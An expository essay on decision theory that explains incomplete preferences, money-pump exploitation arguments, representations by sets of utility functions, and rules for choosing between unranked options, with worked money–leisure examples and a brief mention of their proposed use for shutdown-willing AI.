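# Incomplete preferences and exploitation: whether an agent needs a single utility function

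## What incomplete preferences and exploitation are

An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one nor regards the two as equally good. Orthodox decision theory rules this out with an axiom called completeness. Together with three other axioms, completeness implies that a rational agent maximises a single utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every option. Many philosophers doubt the axiom. Its defenders reply that an agent with incomplete preferences could make a series of trades, each acceptable to it, and end up with less than it could have kept by not trading. The dispute is mainly about human rationality, but it has also come up in AI safety. Petersen (2023) took it up in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences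 as a way to build AI systems that willingly shut down when someone presses a button.

### Preference, indifference and the preferential gap

Formal treatments usually start from one relation, weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives strict preference and indifference from this relation. For any two options X and Y, there are four possible cases, depending on whether X ≽ Y holds and whether Y ≽ X holds.

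| Does the agent rank X at least as high as Y? | Does it rank Y at least as high as X? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X, written X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y, written Y ≻ X |
| yes | yes | indifference, written X ~ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap, written X ∥ Y |

Completeness is the claim that the last row never occurs.

An agent that has never thought about a pair of options does not necessarily have a gap in its preferences. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best need not rank the other four, and nobody has a stored ranking of all possible options. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest exploitation-based defence of the orthodox axioms, treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compared them. He likens this to a calculator, which stores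 no list of sums but can produce any sum on request. On this reading, an agent has a gap only if, after comparing two options, it would neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them.

### Telling a gap from a tie

Indifference and preference gaps look alike at first, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. Slightly improving one option reveals the difference.

An agent who cares only about money is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. Adding a bill to the first pot makes the agent prefer it, and removing one makes the agent prefer the second, so any change to the amount in one pot, however small, breaks the tie. Now suppose an agent is choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and can't say that either is better. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. Most people in this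 position would still have no preference, which means they have a gap in their preferences. A gap has to survive some improvements but not all of them, so an extra million dollars might well settle the choice.

Gustafsson calls one option a sweetening of another if it is certainly better in one dimension the agent cares about and otherwise just like it. A souring is certainly worse in one such dimension instead. In the example used from here on, A is the egg, A+ is the egg plus a dollar, A− is the egg minus a dollar, and B is the album. The agent's preferences are A+ ≻ A ≻ A−, and there is a gap between B and each of the other three.

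Philosophers call this test the small-improvement argument. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, lists de Sousa (1974), Raz (1985) and Sinnott-Armstrong (1985) as its key statements. Wang (2025) explains the reasoning in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. If A and B were equal, then by transitivity an agent that prefers A+ to A would also prefer A+ to B. The agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, so A and B are not equal.

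The argument's weak point is its appeal to transitivity. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the argument counts against completeness only if we have an independent reason to trust transitivity more. An agent might be indifferent between A and B, and between B and A+, but prefer A+ to A. Its preferences would then be complete but intransitive. Gustafsson gives an ordinary example of a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. The drinker can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, but can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker is therefore indifferent between the cup with two lumps and each of the others.

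I think the objection succeeds against anyone who wants the test alone to prove that rational agents may have gaps. It is much weaker against the test as a definition. Gustafsson believes that gaps are irrational, but he still stipulates that a gap must survive some souring. Without that stipulation, the distinction between gaps and ties would be only verbal, because one could relabel all of an orthodox agent's ties as gaps without making it any more open to exploitation.

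An agent that always picks something when made to choose can still have a gap in its preferences. Suppose it has to take either the egg or the album, and it takes the egg on some days and the album on others. This is often taken for indifference, especially by those who define preference in terms of choice, as the economist Paul Samuelson suggested in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him in this, and its separate entry *Decision Theory* reports that most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgments that explain choices. Even behaviour alone can distinguish indifference from a gap if the agent is also offered a choice between the album and a slightly better version of the egg. An indifferent agent will take the better egg every time, while an agent with a gap may still take the album on some days.

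*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls completeness perhaps the most questionable of the utility axioms. According to *Decision Theory*, many authors hold that rationality governs the judgments an agent actually makes but does not require a judgment about every pair. Most decision theorists still impose a weaker requirement, that it be possible to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences without violating any other requirement, especially transitivity. A completion is a complete ordering that keeps all the agent's existing preferences and fills the gaps. The standing example has several completions, since B could go above A+, below A−, or anywhere between.

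### The four axioms, and why one utility function is not enough

The standard link between preferences and numbers comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. Their theorem concerns lotteries, meaning assignments of probabilities to outcomes; a certain outcome is a lottery with only one possible result. They use four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one at least as high as the other.
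- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z, with X likely enough, is better in its eyes than Y, and another, with Z likely enough, is worse.

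An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of u over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. So an agent with even one gap in its preferences is not an expected utility maximiser in this sense.

The failure doesn't depend on probabilities. Suppose that a single function u represented the standing example, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. Then:

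1. The agent prefers neither A nor B, so neither number is higher, and u(A) = u(B).
2. The agent prefers neither A+ nor B, so u(A+) = u(B).
3. Hence u(A+) = u(A), although the agent prefers A+ to A, which requires u(A+) > u(A).

Numbers can't represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Recording the gaps as ties erases a preference that the agent has.

A weaker requirement is that u(X) be greater than u(Y) whenever the agent prefers X to Y, without every difference in the numbers having to match a preference. In the standing example, suppose u(A−) = 1, u(A) = 2 and u(A+) = 3. B can have any number. With u(B) = 10 the album comes first, with u(B) = 0 it comes last, and with u(B) = 2.5 it falls between the egg and the egg plus a dollar. Each of these functions is consistent with the agent's strict preferences but also contains comparisons that the agent doesn't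 make. An agent with gaps therefore has many utility functions of this one-way kind and no reason to single out one of them, so it is a little hasty to say that it "has no utility function". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1962 result by the economist Robert Aumann that, under fairly wide conditions, the original preferences can be recovered from the whole set of such functions, which is why theorists often describe agents of this kind with sets of utility functions.

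The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy a list of axioms exactly when they can be represented by the expected value of a utility function. Showing that an agent loses something by violating the axioms requires a separate argument, because the theorem doesn't cover what happens to such an agent.

### A money pump, and how to read one

The best-known argument of this sort concerns cyclic preferences, and Gustafsson introduces it with a story about a corrupt dean. In 1955, a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (X). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (Y) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (Z). The candidate prefers X to Y and Y to Z, because each time the extra prestige outweighs a small cut in pay. But she prefers Z to X, because the difference in pay between them is large. The dean lets her swap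 X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X, taking a $20 bribe each time. She ends up with her original offer and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

As it stands, the story proves little, because the candidate looks only one step ahead. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do doesn't show that your preferences are bad, so in a fair test the candidate must know every offer in advance. If she knows there will be just these three offers, she can reason backwards from the last (backward induction). At the third offer she would pay to get X back. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with X minus some money, so she would rather refuse it and keep Z. Accepting the first offer then leaves her with Z, which she prefers to X. She makes one trade and stops, and by her own preferences she has lost nothing.

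Gustafsson's repair is to put the payment first. His version, the Upfront Money Pump, has the following decision tree, in which X− is the full professorship minus a small bribe:

```
node 1 -- accept --> X−
   |
 refuse
   |
node 2 -- accept --> Y
   |
 refuse
   |
node 3 -- accept --> Z
   |
 refuse
   |
   X
```

The agent makes a choice at each node, and each path ends in an outcome that the agent keeps. Trees with uncertainty also have chance nodes, where an event outside the agent's control determines the branch. The agent knows the whole tree, and its preferences stay the same throughout. A plan specifies what to do at every node that the agent could reach while following it. Here, an agent that plans to refuse everything ends up with X without paying anything.

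Backward induction starts at the last node, node 3, where the candidate would take Z because she prefers it to X. Node 2 is therefore in effect a choice between Y and Z, and she would take Y. That makes node 1 in effect a choice between X− and Y. If the bribe is small enough, she still prefers X− to Y, so she pays. She knowingly ends up with X− when she could have had X.

The pump depends partly on two assumptions about money, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out for the simpler version. The agent must be able to combine the options with payments, and for each swap it wants, there must always be some payment it would make to get it, whatever has happened before. A third assumption is that at each node the agent looks only at what it can still get and ignores what it has already turned down. The candidate could resolve to refuse every offer, but at node 3 she would then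 have to keep X while preferring Z. A cyclic agent can escape only by acting against one of its own preferences, which makes cycles the clearest case of exploitation.

### What counts as exploitation

The candidate's plan is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan is better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Domination can take the form of a sure loss, where the agent ends with a soured version of something it could have kept, or a forgone sure gain, where the agent ends with an option when it could have had a sweetened version of it.

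Gustafsson counts only a sure loss as evidence of irrationality. He supports this with a case in which an agent faces an endless series of offers, each of which adds a little money. If the agent accepts them all, it must hand everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever it stops, one more trade would have left it richer. So an agent that quite reasonably prefers more money to less can't avoid forgoing a sure gain. Petersen's standard does include forgone gains, but his decision trees have finitely many nodes, so they exclude this case.

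Money pumps also differ in whether the agent's preferences force her towards the loss. The Upfront Money Pump is forcing, because the candidate's preferences compel her to go along at every step. In a non-forcing pump, her preferences permit each step towards the loss, but at one or more steps they also permit her to do something else. Such a pump is unreliable for an exploiter because the agent may choose otherwise, but an agent who goes along with every step ends up just as badly off. Gaps make non-forcing pumps possible, because an agent with the standing preferences may trade A for B and then B for A− without acting against any preference at either step.

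Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if it is immune to all forcing money pumps, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would permit it to. An invulnerable agent is both, although Petersen notes that an opportunistic agent is already unexploitable, because an agent that never accepts a sure loss can't have preferences that compel it to accept one.

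Can an agent with gaps in its preferences be unexploitable, meaning that no series of offers forces it to accept a sure loss? Can it also be opportunistic, meaning that it never ends up with a dominated outcome that its preferences allow but don't require?

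## Representing incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions

To work out what an agent with gaps in its preferences would do in a series of trades, we need a description that includes those gaps, which a single utility function can't provide. The usual remedy, as Hill (2016) describes it, is to drop completeness, keep the other standard axioms, and replace the single function with a set of functions. The agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high a number as Y. Theorists call this a multi-utility representation.

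The agent prefers X to Y if every function ranks X at least as high as Y and at least one ranks it higher. It is indifferent if every function gives the two the same number. It has a preferential gap between them if some function ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher.

### An example with money and leisure

Suppose someone compares jobs by money and leisure, and values a job at w·money + (1−w)·leisure. They haven't settled on one weight w, and every w from 0.4 to 0.6 seems reasonable to them. Let A be a job with 10 units of money and no leisure, written (10, 0), and let B be a job with no money and 10 units of leisure, written (0, 10).

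| Option | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A− = (9, 0) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| A = (10, 0) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| A+ = (11, 0) | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| (15, 0) | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| B = (0, 10) | 6 | 5 | 4 |

At every weight, A+ is above A and A is above A−, so the agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−. B is above all three at w = 0.4 and below all three at w = 0.6, so there is a gap between B and each of them. The example of the egg and the album has the same pattern.

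The ten units of leisure are worth 15 units of money at w = 0.4 and about 6.7 at w = 0.6. The agent does not rank any sum between those two against B, so adding 1 to A's money leaves A and B unranked. A's money must rise by 5 before A is at least as good as B for every w, and it must fall by about 3.3 before the agent prefers B.

The utility functions at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 give the same preferences as the whole range, because each option's value is linear in w. If A+ beats A at both of those weights, it also beats A at every weight between them.

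### The representation theorem

The example starts with the functions and derives the preferences. A representation theorem goes the other way, from conditions on preferences to the existence of a suitable set. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the standard one, for preferences over lotteries. The conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's without completeness, stated for weak preference, plus a trivial one that completeness used to supply:

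- Reflexivity: the agent ranks every lottery at least as high as itself.
- Transitivity, exactly as in their list.
- Independence: the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when it ranks a gamble between X and some third lottery Z at least as high as the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks each lottery in one sequence at least as high as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then it ranks the limit of the first at least as high as the limit of the second.

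If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. The theorem requires the prizes to form a compact metric space. That covers any finite list of prizes, and all sums of money between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. If U has only one member, the formula is the ordinary rule of expected utility.

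*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) explains geometrically why a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences when there are finitely many prizes. Independence implies that a preference between two options depends only on the difference between them. We can therefore describe the agent's preferences by the set of changes it regards as no worse, wherever it starts. Any two such changes add up to another such change, so the set forms a convex cone, which is a wedge with its point at zero.

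In the money–leisure example, a change of a units of money and b units of leisure lies in the wedge when 0.4a + 0.6b ≥ 0 and 0.6a + 0.4b ≥ 0. Going from A to A+ is the change (1, 0), which satisfies both inequalities. Going from B to A is the change (10, −10), which fails the first inequality, and the reverse change (−10, 10) fails the second. If the preferences were complete, every change or its reverse would lie in the wedge. The wedge would then be a half-plane, and one function could describe it because a half-plane has a single straight edge.

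Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok also show that the preferences determine the wedge uniquely, although different sets of utility functions can describe the same wedge. For example, the two extreme weights alone describe the same agent as the full range of weights.

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory using utility functions that give preferred options higher utility, but can also rank options the agent finds incomparable. A single function of this kind therefore can't distinguish preference from incomparability. The 2004 theorem improves on this by using a set of utility functions that represents the preferences exactly, so the preferences can be recovered from the set.

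Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems in his original paper was false as stated, but that it held if a finite number of linear functions defined the preferences or if the continuity assumption was stronger. He published another correction in 2019. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, a standard continuity assumption guarantees a set of utility functions when the space of options has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

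### Gaps from beliefs and gaps from tastes

The theorem for lotteries assumes the probabilities are known, so it covers only gaps in preferences that come from the agent's tastes, including its attitude to risk. An agent can also have gaps because it doesn't know what to believe. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone who can't choose between two insurance policies. This person may be unsure how likely they are to fall ill or how much risk they are willing to bear.

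Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, models uncertainty about likelihoods. He starts from the framework of Anscombe and Aumann, in which an option assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world, and the agent's preferences reveal how likely it takes each state to be. Without completeness, the agent has one utility function u but a set Π of probability distributions:

X ≽ Y if and only if E_π[u(X)] ≥ E_π[u(Y)] for every π in Π.

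(Bewley adds an inertia assumption, that the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers, but this is a rule for choosing and not part of the formula.)

One of the gambles in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment pays $2 if a dictionary's word of the day is a verb and $14 if it isn't. Suppose an agent cares only about expected money and puts the chance of a verb anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2. The gamble is then worth between $8 and $11 to the agent, who can't rank it against a guaranteed $10. Adding a dollar to both payoffs raises the range to $9–$12, and the agent still can't rank the two. Adding two dollars raises it to $10–$13, which makes the gamble at least as good as the $10. The small-improvement test therefore gives the same result whether a gap in preferences comes from beliefs or from tastes.

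An agent may be unsure about both its probabilities and its utilities. *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences* gives axioms for an agent with a set of probabilities and a set of utility functions, where one option is better only if it has higher expected utility under every combination of the two. Nau's more general model uses a set of probability–utility pairs, so a particular probability may be paired only with particular utilities, as it would be if the agent had several advisers who differed about both.

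Deleting completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms isn't enough to get such a set, because the average of two probability-utility pairs is usually not itself such a pair. Take a prize that lies between a worst prize with utility 0 and a best prize with utility 1. One adviser gives state 1 a probability of 0.1 and the prize a utility of 0.1, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.4. If both advisers prefer one option to another, that option also scores higher on the average of their valuations. But in that average, state 1 has a probability of 0.2 and the prize has no single utility, since its utility is 0.325 in state 1 and about 0.23 in state 2.

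Nau shows that the axioms yield a convex set of state-dependent valuations, at least one of which is a probability–utility pair. To get a representation that uses only such pairs, he has to strengthen the axiom of state-independence. The ordinary axiom says roughly that if an agent prefers one lottery to another given some event, it also does so given any other event. This is enough when preferences are complete, but when they are incomplete, there may be few preferences for the axiom to extend to other events. In one of Nau's examples, every pair that fits the agent's stated preferences gives a particular option an expected utility of at least 0.564, but the ordinary axioms guarantee only 0.5.

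Petersen's results on exploitation use a related theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley. According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the theorem represents a broad class of agents with incomplete preferences by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a desirability function. Desirability plays the same role as expected utility but applies to propositions. Petersen considers only agents with precise beliefs, so the gaps in their preferences come from desirability alone.

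The two sources can be measured separately. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, isolate beliefs by comparing a bet on an event with lotteries that have the same two prizes and known odds. Because the prizes are the same, tastes don't affect the comparison, and the range of odds that the agent can't rank against the bet measures how imprecise its beliefs are. For the agent betting on verbs, this range runs from 1/4 to 1/2. Karni and Vierø isolate tastes by finding the range of certain sums that the agent can't rank against a lottery with known odds. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, show that, given independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness characterises the agents whose indecision has just one of these sources.

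People probably have gaps in their preferences from both tastes and imprecise beliefs, and the balance depends on the choices the experimenter offers. Nielsen and Rigotti let people skip comparisons they couldn't make, and 39% of the main sample skipped at least one, although people skipped only about 3% of comparisons. Among those who reported being unsure how likely a verb was, 43% skipped a comparison, compared with 36% of those who reported being certain. Stating the odds outright left the overall share unchanged, so imprecise beliefs can't explain the gaps that remained. They conclude that tastes are the main source. Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, report choices that fit Bewley's model but no model that assumes completeness. As Karni and Vierø describe the design, subjects chose between a bet, a lottery with the same prizes, and a 50–50 mixture of the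 two. About half chose the mixture several times but sometimes refused to pay to keep it. Tastes can't easily explain that pattern, because the prizes were the same.

### Why lower and upper utilities are not enough

Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, use a simpler model than a set of utility functions. They give each option two numbers, a lower and an upper utility, and trace the idea to the theorist Peter Fishburn. An agent prefers X to Y if X's lower utility exceeds Y's upper utility. If the two intervals are identical, the agent is indifferent. If they overlap but aren't identical, the agent can't rank the options. The model is convenient for their purpose of estimating from voting data how many people have incomplete preferences.

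The model gives the wrong results for the jobs. A is worth between 4 and 6, and A+ between 4.4 and 6.6. Because these intervals overlap, the model no longer ranks A+ above A, although A+ is the same job with more money. B is also worth between 4 and 6, so the model treats A and B as a tie. These errors arise because an interval doesn't record which weight produced which number. A+ is worth 4.4 only at the weight that makes A worth 4, so comparing A+ at its worst with A at its best uses two different weights.

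Choosing different intervals would help with the standing example, but only up to a point. If A−, A and A+ have exact values of 1, 2 and 3, and B runs from 0 to 10, the intervals reproduce all the preferences and gaps. Now add B+ = (0, 11), the second job with a little more leisure. The agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and it can't rank A+ against B or B+ against A. No intervals can reproduce this:

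1. The agent prefers A+ to A, so A's upper utility is below A+'s lower utility.
2. The agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, so A+'s lower utility is no higher than B's upper utility.
3. The agent prefers B+ to B, so B's upper utility is below B+'s lower utility.
4. Hence A's upper utility is below B+'s lower utility, and the model implies a preference for B+ over A, which the agent doesn't have.

So the interval model can't allow small improvements to both options without closing one of the gaps. A set of functions can.

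### When the gaps can be filled

Whether an agent's preferences have a completion depends on a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. An agent is Suzumura consistent if, whenever it ranks X₁ at least as high as X₂, X₂ at least as high as X₃, and so on down to Xₙ, it doesn't strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁.

The coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar, but prefers three lumps to one, violates Suzumura consistency. The condition is weaker than transitivity. An agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, can have a gap between X and Z and still be consistent. A gap is not a weak preference, so it can't be a link in a cycle, and the gaps between B and the versions of A don't violate the condition.

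Petersen cites a result by Walter Bossert and Suzumura (2010) that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a completion that is transitive. It is necessary because, in a transitive ordering, a chain of weak preferences from X₁ to Xₙ puts X₁ at least as high as Xₙ, which contradicts a preference for Xₙ. To see that it is sufficient, one can build the completion:

1. Wherever a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y, rank X at least as high as Y. This can't overturn a strict preference for Y, because the chain would then have closed a forbidden cycle.
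2. Take any pair that is still unranked and put one option, say X, above the other. This could cause a conflict only if a chain already led from Y back to X, and in that case the previous step would have ranked the pair.
3. Add whatever follows by transitivity, and repeat until there are no unranked pairs. (With infinitely many options, the argument needs the axiom of choice.)

The second step doesn't favour X, so there is also a completion that ranks Y above X. If an agent's preferences are transitive, they are therefore exactly the rankings on which all their completions agree. This is the multi-utility idea without probabilities. If the preferences are consistent but not transitive, all their completions also include the rankings that transitivity requires but the agent lacks, so no set of utility functions can represent the preferences exactly.

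When the options include lotteries, a useful completion should also satisfy independence, which Suzumura consistency doesn't ensure. A multi-utility representation helps find one that does. In the money–leisure example, the function with w = 0.5 preserves all the agent's preferences and ranks the remaining pairs. The function with w = 0.4 doesn't qualify, because it gives (15, 0) and B equal utility, but the agent prefers (15, 0).

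### What a gap might be

Three accounts of gaps are prominent in philosophy. Two of them are primarily about which option is better, and they apply to preferences to the extent that an agent prefers what it judges to be better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that two options can be comparable without one being better or the two being equal. She calls such options "on a par". She compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Neither seems greater, and a slightly more creative Mozart still wouldn't seem to beat Michelangelo, so they aren't equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each a little better than the last, leading from the bad one to Michelangelo. She argues that such a small difference can't make Mozart comparable with one sculptor but not the next, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too. This argument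 has the form of a sorites paradox, which reasons that adding one grain never makes a heap, and anyone who distrusts that reasoning has reason to distrust Chang's.

John Broome thinks gaps are a matter of vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, in which it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. If we improve the egg by small amounts, the point at which it becomes better than the album is surely vague. Suppose that near this point it is false that the album is better, but not false that the egg is. Broome's principle is that the egg is then better, because only one of the two claims has anything in its favour. So if the point is vague, there is no region in which both claims are false. Erik Carlson and other critics reject Broome's principle.

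On a third account, a gap in an agent's preferences is an unfinished judgement. Isaac Levi describes agents who have to act before they have resolved a conflict between their values. Amartya Sen distinguishes tentative incompleteness, which more thought or information might remove, from assertive incompleteness, which the agent regards as final. Only the tentative kind fits this account. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) similarly describe a policymaker who reasons in order to arrive at well-defined preferences. They model her with two preference relations. An incomplete relation contains the preferences she could justify to any reasonable person, and a complete one covers the decisions she has to make anyway.

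Psychological experiments offer this account some support. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) describe a study of two plans for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. When subjects chose directly between the plans, 48% took the full clean-up. When they instead gave a figure that would make the plans equally good, and researchers inferred their preferences from it, only 12% favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count such shifts as incompleteness because they think a preference must stay the same under irrelevant changes in how it is elicited. But a person with a settled preference might report it badly under one of the two methods, so the shifts alone don't establish that subjects lacked a settled preference.

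The formal model records which pairs the agent leaves unranked, and the same set of functions fits all three accounts. For Chang, the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 describe options that are on a par, and no weight is the right one. On the vagueness account, they are the admissible ways of making "better" precise, although the model then puts the edge of the gap at exactly 15 units of money, a sharper boundary than Broome would draw. On the third account, they are the weights the agent hasn't yet ruled out, and the set should shrink as the agent thinks.

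The choice between accounts can still affect which axioms one accepts. Nau discusses a proposal by the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld that an agent must prefer X to Y if ranking Y at least as high as X would lead it to violate the axioms. This is reasonable if there is a correct ranking that the agent hasn't yet found. Nau objects that the point of dropping completeness was to let an agent judge two options non-comparable, and an agent that does so can rule out one ranking without accepting the opposite one.

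## Choosing between options that cannot be ranked

An agent's set of utility functions determines which options it prefers, but not how it chooses between two it can't rank. Someone with offers for both jobs, A and B, still has to sign one contract. To predict or recommend a choice, we have to add a rule, and the rules theorists have proposed give different answers even when there are very few options.

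Bradley distinguishes between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent actually makes. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* adopts this distinction. Most of the rules identify only which options are permissible. If there are several, the agent has to choose between them by some means other than preference.

The table applies seven rules to a single choice from A, A+ and B, using the utilities from the money–leisure example. (A series of choices needs further rules, which compare whole plans.)

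| Rule | The agent may choose an option if | Permitted from {A, A+, B} |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | it ranks the option at least as high as every other one available | nothing |
| Maximality | it strictly prefers no available option to this one | A+ or B |
| Strong maximality (Bradley) | the option is maximal and the agent isn't indifferent between it and an eliminated option | A+ or B |
| E-admissibility (Levi) | some utility function in the set, or some mixture of them, puts the option at the top | A+ or B |
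| Veto rule, combined with maximality | the option is maximal and no function puts it below the agent's current option | A+ if the agent now has A or A+; B if it now has B |
| Random picking | a chance device selects the option from the maximal ones | A+ or B, by chance |
| Worst-case maximisation | the option's lowest utility across the set is at least as high as any other option's lowest | A+ |

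### Maximality

Optimality, the usual rule for complete preferences, permits no option here because the agent ranks neither A+ nor B at least as high as the other. Maximality requires only that the agent not prefer any other available option to the one chosen. A finite menu always contains a maximal option, provided the agent's strict preferences don't form a cycle.

Beresteanu and Rigotti treat maximality as all that rationality requires and work out how much an observer can then learn from choices. If someone takes B when A+ was available, we can infer only that they didn't prefer A+, not that they rank B at least as high. If 60% of people choose the first of two options, the share who prefer it could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. Predictions also become weaker. When preferences are incomplete, making an option more attractive can reduce the number of people who choose it, which can't happen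 when preferences are complete. A modest improvement leaves many people still unable to rank the options, and more of them than before may happen to pick the other one.

Strong maximality differs from maximality only when preferences are intransitive. Suppose we add an option C that the agent considers exactly as good as A but can't rank against A+. The agent prefers no option to C, so maximality permits it. Strong maximality first eliminates A, because the agent prefers A+, and then eliminates C, because the agent considers it equal to A. B survives because the agent can't rank it against A, which is different from considering them equal. If the agent's preferences were transitive, it would also prefer A+ to C, and the two rules would give the same answer.

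An agent that picks at random must first use maximality to narrow the menu. If it picked from the whole menu, it would sometimes take A when it could have had A+.

### Why maximality breaks property beta

Sen proposed a consistency condition, property beta, for what happens when a menu grows. If an agent may choose either of two options from a small menu, then after the menu grows it must be permissible to choose both of them or neither. Maximality violates this condition:

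1. From {A, B}, the agent may choose A or B, since it prefers neither.
2. From {A, A+, B}, it may not choose A, since it prefers A+ to A.
3. It may still choose B, since it doesn't prefer A+ or A to B.

Complete and transitive preferences can't produce this pattern. An agent with such preferences may choose either A or B only if it is indifferent between them, and then anything better than A is also better than B.

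Maximality does satisfy the companion condition, property alpha, which requires that an option permissible in a large menu stay permissible in any smaller menu that contains it. This holds because removing options can't introduce a better one. If a rule always permits something and satisfies both alpha and beta on every finite menu, it amounts to choosing the top options in some complete and transitive ranking. So no such rule can permit either option from {A, B}, either option from {A+, B}, and only A+ from {A, A+}, because the ranking would have to put A level with B, B level with A+, and A+ above A, which violates transitivity.

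This makes beta a poor argument for completeness. The condition is plausible if two options must be equally good whenever an agent may choose either, but someone who believes in gaps denies that. The violation still matters in other ways. According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, strong maximality fails a condition of this kind, called Set Expansion, and this is partly why backward induction with that rule doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids dominated outcomes.

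### E-admissibility and the option in the middle

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, is stricter than maximality. In the jobs example they agree, because B has the highest value at w = 0.4 and A+ has the highest at w = 0.6. They disagree about the following menu, in which λ is a weight between 0 and 1:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| u₂ | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| λu₁ + (1−λ)u₂ | 10λ | 10(1−λ) | 4 |

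Z is maximal. The agent doesn't prefer X to Z, because Z scores higher on u₂, and it doesn't prefer Y to Z, because Z scores higher on u₁. But Z isn't the best option on u₁, u₂ or any mixture of them. If λ is at least 1/2, X scores at least 5, and if λ is smaller, Y scores more than 5. Z would therefore have to score at least 5 to be E-admissible.

Z is E-admissible against X alone and against Y alone, but not when X and Y are both available, so we can't apply Levi's rule by comparing the three options in pairs.

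The argument for excluding Z is that an agent torn between u₁ and u₂ should choose an option that is best under at least one way of resolving the conflict. Levi counts compromises, which are mixtures of u₁ and u₂, as possible resolutions, but Z is not best under any of them. The argument is less persuasive if the agent will never resolve the conflict. Suppose X and Y are demanding ways of life, each worthless by the other's standards, and Z is a life that is tolerable by both. Choosing Z doesn't seem irrational.

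A defender of E-admissibility can reply that the agent could toss a fair coin to choose between X and Y. The toss has an expected utility of 5 under both u₁ and u₂, so the agent prefers it to Z. More generally, with finitely many options and utility functions, if an option is not best under any mixture of the functions, some lottery over the other options is better under every function. So if the agent can randomise without losing utility, maximality excludes Z as well. An agent that objects to the toss because either outcome is worth nothing under one of its utility functions is rejecting the multi-utility representation itself, on which an option is better if every function ranks it higher.

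### Letting the current option decide

Under the veto rule, the choice depends on what the agent already has. An agent with job A may leave it for A+, which is better at every weight, but not for B, because at w = 0.6 B is worth 4 and A is worth 6. An agent with job B keeps it, because at w = 0.4 A+ is worth only 4.4 and B is worth 6. Two agents with the same preferences and the same menu can therefore make different choices. Bewley's inertia assumption is slightly stricter, since it also rules out a move between options that the agent considers equally good. Theorists also use the veto rule to describe a committee in which every member can block a change.

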